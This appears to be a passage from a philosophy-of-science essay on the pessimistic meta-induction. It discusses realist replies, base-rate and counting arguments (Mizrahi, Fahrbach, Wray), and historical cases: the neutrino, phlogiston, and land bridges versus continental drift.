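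Many realists reply that the successful parts of the rejected theories were roughly true. Chemists no longer believe in phlogiston, but they still think burning and rusting are the same kind of process, and that heating a metal's ore with charcoal reverses it. Physicists dropped the ether but kept Augustin Fresnel's formulas for how much light a surface reflects. Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, calls this one of the most prominent realist strategies and adds new historical cases that test it.

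Laudan had anticipated the reply and thought it conceded too much. If successful predictions support only some parts of a theory, its claims about hidden things may be among the parts they don't support. Stanford adds that realists identify the parts responsible for a theory's success by looking at which ones survived. Maxwell, who thought waves could not exist without a medium, would have called the ether indispensable. The reply therefore explains past success better than it identifies which parts of current theories to believe.

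In *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Gyenis (2025) looks for something that later theories keep even when they drop the entities of earlier ones. A theory groups regions of space and time together if the same descriptions fit what someone could observe in them. Gyenis calls this grouping the theory's empirical structure. For example, both the caloric theory and the modern theory of heat can distinguish a room where ice is melting from one where it stays frozen. If later physics has always kept the distinctions that earlier physics could draw, future physics will probably keep today's.

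Gyenis illustrates this historical premise but does not defend it in detail. One apparent exception is N-rays, radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot thought he could detect in the early 1900s. Physicists later stopped distinguishing places with N-rays from places without them. Gyenis answers that Blondlot could never tell such places apart, as basic precautions against bias would have shown.

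The premise is plausible, partly because so little is needed for it to be true. It would fail only if physicists discarded a theory that let them draw some observable distinction and had no other theory that let them draw it. Gyenis accepts that this optimism is compatible with the pessimistic induction, since physicists could drop every hidden entity from their theories and keep the observable distinctions. The argument is therefore more useful to a constructive empiricist than to a realist.

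### Why a list of failures is not a rate

A long list of successful theories that turned out to be false would not show that success is a poor sign of truth. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 past theories were true, and that 90 percent of true theories succeed but only 10 percent of false ones do. Then 45 true theories and 95 false ones succeeded, so about two thirds of the successful theories were false even though success is a good test. If 500 of 1,000 current theories are true, and the success rates are the same, then 450 true theories and 50 false ones succeed, so 90 percent of the successful theories are true. Critics who make this point accuse pessimists of ignoring base rates. But the calculation helps the realist only if a larger share of theories is true today than in the past, and a pessimist will want a reason to believe that.

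A count can also mislead if a few fields produce most of the failures. In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Fahrbach writes R for the number of successful theories that scientists rejected and N for the number they hold now, one in each field. The share of failures is R/(R + N). If 100 fields have each replaced three theories, the share is 300/400, or three quarters. The share is the same if ten fields have each replaced thirty theories and the other ninety none, but then we would have little reason to expect changes in the ninety stable fields.

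### Attempts to count

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi tried to replace the lists with random samples. A search of two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for "theory", "entity" and "posit" produced 1,046 entries. Mizrahi drew 40 of them at random and sorted them.

| Status | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32 | electrons, enzymes, covalent bonds |
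| Abandoned | 3 | ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
| Debated | 5 | superstrings, multiverse, jumping genes |

If the sample were fair, the margin of error would put the accepted share between about 65 and 90 percent. The larger problem is that modern scientific dictionaries mainly explain ideas scientists still use. They include some discarded ones, such as phlogiston, but they are unlikely to cover three centuries of failures evenly. Someone who sampled a chemistry dictionary from 1820 would have found caloric among the accepted entities. Some of the sorting is also doubtful. Biologists established long ago that some genes jump from place to place, and epigenesis, the idea that an embryo's parts form gradually, is broadly correct.

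Mizrahi also points out that oxygen and molecules have been part of science for more than two centuries, while phlogiston lasted from about 1703 to 1780 and caloric from about 1783 to 1850. But longevity is a weak sign of truth, because astronomers believed in crystalline spheres for well over a thousand years. It would be fairer to list every hidden thing in a reference work from, say, 1850 and count how many of them scientists still accept.

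Fahrbach reports that John Ioannidis examined 49 clinical studies, each cited more than 1,000 times. Larger or better studies later contradicted 16 percent of the claims that a treatment worked, and found weaker effects for another 16 percent. Because Ioannidis chose the studies by citation count, the result is a real failure rate. But it concerns single studies of observable effects, so we cannot apply it to theories about hidden mechanisms.

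Fahrbach argues that the failures are old. Scientists published about 3 million articles before 1916 and at least 60 million by 2010, so roughly 95 percent of all scientific work came after every change on Laudan's list. At least 80 percent came after 1950. He argues that the most successful theories hardly changed in that period. Examples include evolution, the 92 natural elements, the role of bacteria and viruses in disease, and the existence of billions of galaxies.

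Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, objects that this quietly claims a privileged position for our own time. Fahrbach's own formula shows why that is a problem. If output doubles every 20 years, the share of all work done in the last *t* years is always

1 − (1/2)^(*t*/20)

A physicist in 1890 could have said that the ether theory of light had been stable for 70 years, during which scientists had done 91 percent of all scientific work up to then. Physicists abandoned the theory a few decades later.

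Fahrbach's better answer, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, is that the absolute amount and quality of evidence matter, and that today's best theories have passed far more tests than any refuted theory did. That is probably true of the germ theory of disease. But the number of articles is a crude measure of testing. An analysis reported in Physics World found that knowledge has grown at a fairly steady pace while publications multiplied. If growth had been perfectly steady since 1700, only about a fifth of what we knew in 2010 would date from after 1950.

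Fahrbach admits that "most successful" is vague, which makes it tempting to leave out any theory that later changed. Several of the examples, such as galaxies and past ice ages, are also observable in van Fraassen's sense. The argument is therefore most convincing for theories that scientists have tested in many independent ways, and it gives much less support for hypotheses they have tested little or not at all.

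### The neutrino

Individual cases can show which kinds of reasoning worked if we look at what people knew before the answer was found. Some atoms emit electrons when they decay. If the electron were the only thing emitted, it should always carry the same energy, but experiments found every value up to a maximum. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster measured the heat from one such substance. The heat per decay matched the electrons' average energy, about a third of the maximum, so the missing energy had not stayed in the apparatus.

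In beta decay, the emitted electron usually carries less energy than the nucleus loses. Niels Bohr suggested that energy might be conserved only on average. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried off the difference. Bohr's idea was more parsimonious because it added no new kind of particle, but Pauli's preserved a law that had held everywhere else, and the same particle could account for the missing spin.

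The indirect evidence soon favoured Pauli. The electrons' energies had a sharp upper limit, equal to the energy the atom had lost. We would expect this if two particles shared a fixed amount of energy, but not if energy were conserved only on average. In 1934 Enrico Fermi used the neutrino in a theory that predicted how many electrons should have each energy. Bohr gave up his objection in 1936.

Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1934 that a neutrino could cross about 1,000 light years of solid matter, and concluded that there was no practical way to observe one. But nuclear reactors produce enormous numbers of neutrinos. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines placed tanks of water near a reactor, where more than ten trillion neutrinos passed through each square centimetre every second. Occasionally a neutrino struck a proton and produced two flashes of radiation a few millionths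 of a second apart. They saw about three such pairs an hour, and the rate fell when the reactor was off.

Agreement with well-tested laws favored Pauli's hypothesis, which proved correct, although a preference for fewer kinds of thing counted against it. This does not establish a general rule, because astronomers were also protecting a well-tested law when they postulated Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Pauli's hypothesis had the advantage of explaining several facts with one particle. Physicists later found two more kinds of neutrino, so even the assumption that there was only one kind was too simple.

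### Phlogiston

Phlogiston also had impressive indirect support. Chemists thought that a metal gives off phlogiston when it burns or rusts, leaving a powder called a calx. Joseph Priestley came to believe that inflammable air, which we call hydrogen, was phlogiston. If so, a calx heated in hydrogen should absorb the gas and turn back into metal. In the early 1780s Priestley tried this with a calx of lead. The gas disappeared and lead formed. Chemists now explain that the hydrogen combined with oxygen from the calx to make water.

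The phlogiston theory had trouble explaining why metals get heavier when they turn to calx, since they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. In 1774 Antoine Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed vessel and found that the total weight did not change. When he opened the vessel, air rushed in, and the weight of this air matched the weight the tin had gained. The tin had evidently taken something from the air.

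No single weighing refuted phlogiston, because some of its defenders suggested that it had negative weight, and others that the metal absorbed something else as the phlogiston left. Lavoisier and his allies finally persuaded most chemists by accounting for the weights in one reaction after another and by showing, in the 1780s, that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, which explained Priestley's result. Richard Kirwan, one of phlogiston's leading defenders, gave it up in 1791.

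Lavoisier presented the rejection of phlogiston as a victory for parsimony, but his 1789 list of elements included caloric, another undetected substance, which chemists abandoned about sixty years later. Careful accounting for weight was a much better guide than parsimony. It gave chemists evidence against phlogiston, but it could not do the same for caloric because they already assumed that caloric weighed nothing.

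### Land bridges and moving continents

In 1761 the French naturalist Buffon observed that regions separated by natural barriers have different species. There were puzzling exceptions, such as remote islands that shared species with distant continents. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace explained both facts by dispersal and natural selection. Animals and plants occasionally cross a barrier on currents, winds or floating ice, and then evolve separately. Extensionists thought instead that land had once connected the regions. Most of them proposed land bridges that had since sunk, and in the 1950s Léon Croizat argued that the movement of the earth's crust had split populations apart.

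Dispersal was the simpler hypothesis, because it needed no lost land and no moving crust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complained that extensionists invented a new land bridge for each awkward species. Experiments also supported dispersal. Darwin soaked the seeds of 87 kinds of plant in salt water, and 64 kinds still sprouted after 28 days. The evidence against dispersal included fossils of Mesosaurus, a small reptile that probably could not cross an ocean, which were found in both South America and southern Africa.

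Established physics counted against both sunken land bridges and moving continents. Wegener pointed out that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a large land bridge could not simply sink. But physicists knew of no force that could push a continent through the earth's crust. Harold Jeffreys, who had proposed giving simpler laws higher prior probabilities, rejected moving continents for this reason and never changed his mind.

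The decisive evidence that the earth's crust consists of moving plates came from the ocean floor in the 1960s. Molten rock rises along mid-ocean ridges and is magnetized in the direction of the earth's field as it cools. The field reverses from time to time, so if the floor is spreading, matching magnetic stripes should form on both sides of a ridge. Surveys found these stripes, and within a few years most geologists accepted that the plates move.

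The more parsimonious theory was therefore right to omit most of the sunken bridges, but it should have included moving continents. Dispersal matters too, since the ancestors of South America's monkeys arrived from Africa roughly 35 to 40 million years ago, long after the Atlantic had opened. Counting postulated causes did not separate the good additions from the bad one. Scientists accepted the moving crust because it explained magnetic stripes, which have nothing to do with where animals live, whereas most of the bridges never gained such independent support.

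### Hypotheses that never get a verdict

All three cases are in the record because somebody eventually made observations that settled the main question. Hypotheses that nobody can ever test can't be counted as right or wrong, however many there are. Nobody has been able to decisively test four of the five debated entries in Mizrahi's sample: superstrings, supermembranes, the multiverse and preons (hypothetical parts of quarks).

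Suppose that scientists have proposed 200 hypotheses about hidden things, tested 100 of them, and found 70 of those to be true. The success rate among the tested hypotheses is 70 percent, but the rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 35 percent, if every untested hypothesis is false, to 85 percent, if every one is true. Testing more hypotheses would narrow this range, but only by shrinking the untested group.

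We can't use the 70 percent as an estimate for the others, because chance did not decide which hypotheses scientists could test. Cowan and Reines could detect neutrinos because neutrinos occasionally interact with ordinary matter, and physicists are more likely to pay for an experiment when they already think a hypothesis is promising. People in a field also learn from tests which of their habits to distrust. Chemists learned from weighing materials that the idea of phlogiston had misled them, but people who study something untestable get no such corrections. Their hypotheses may well be wrong more often than the record suggests, though nobody can measure by how much.

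The neutrino hypothesis seemed untestable for two decades, but it belongs in the record only because the obstacle to testing it turned out to be practical. Its success is therefore at best weak evidence about hypotheses that no reactor or detector could ever test.
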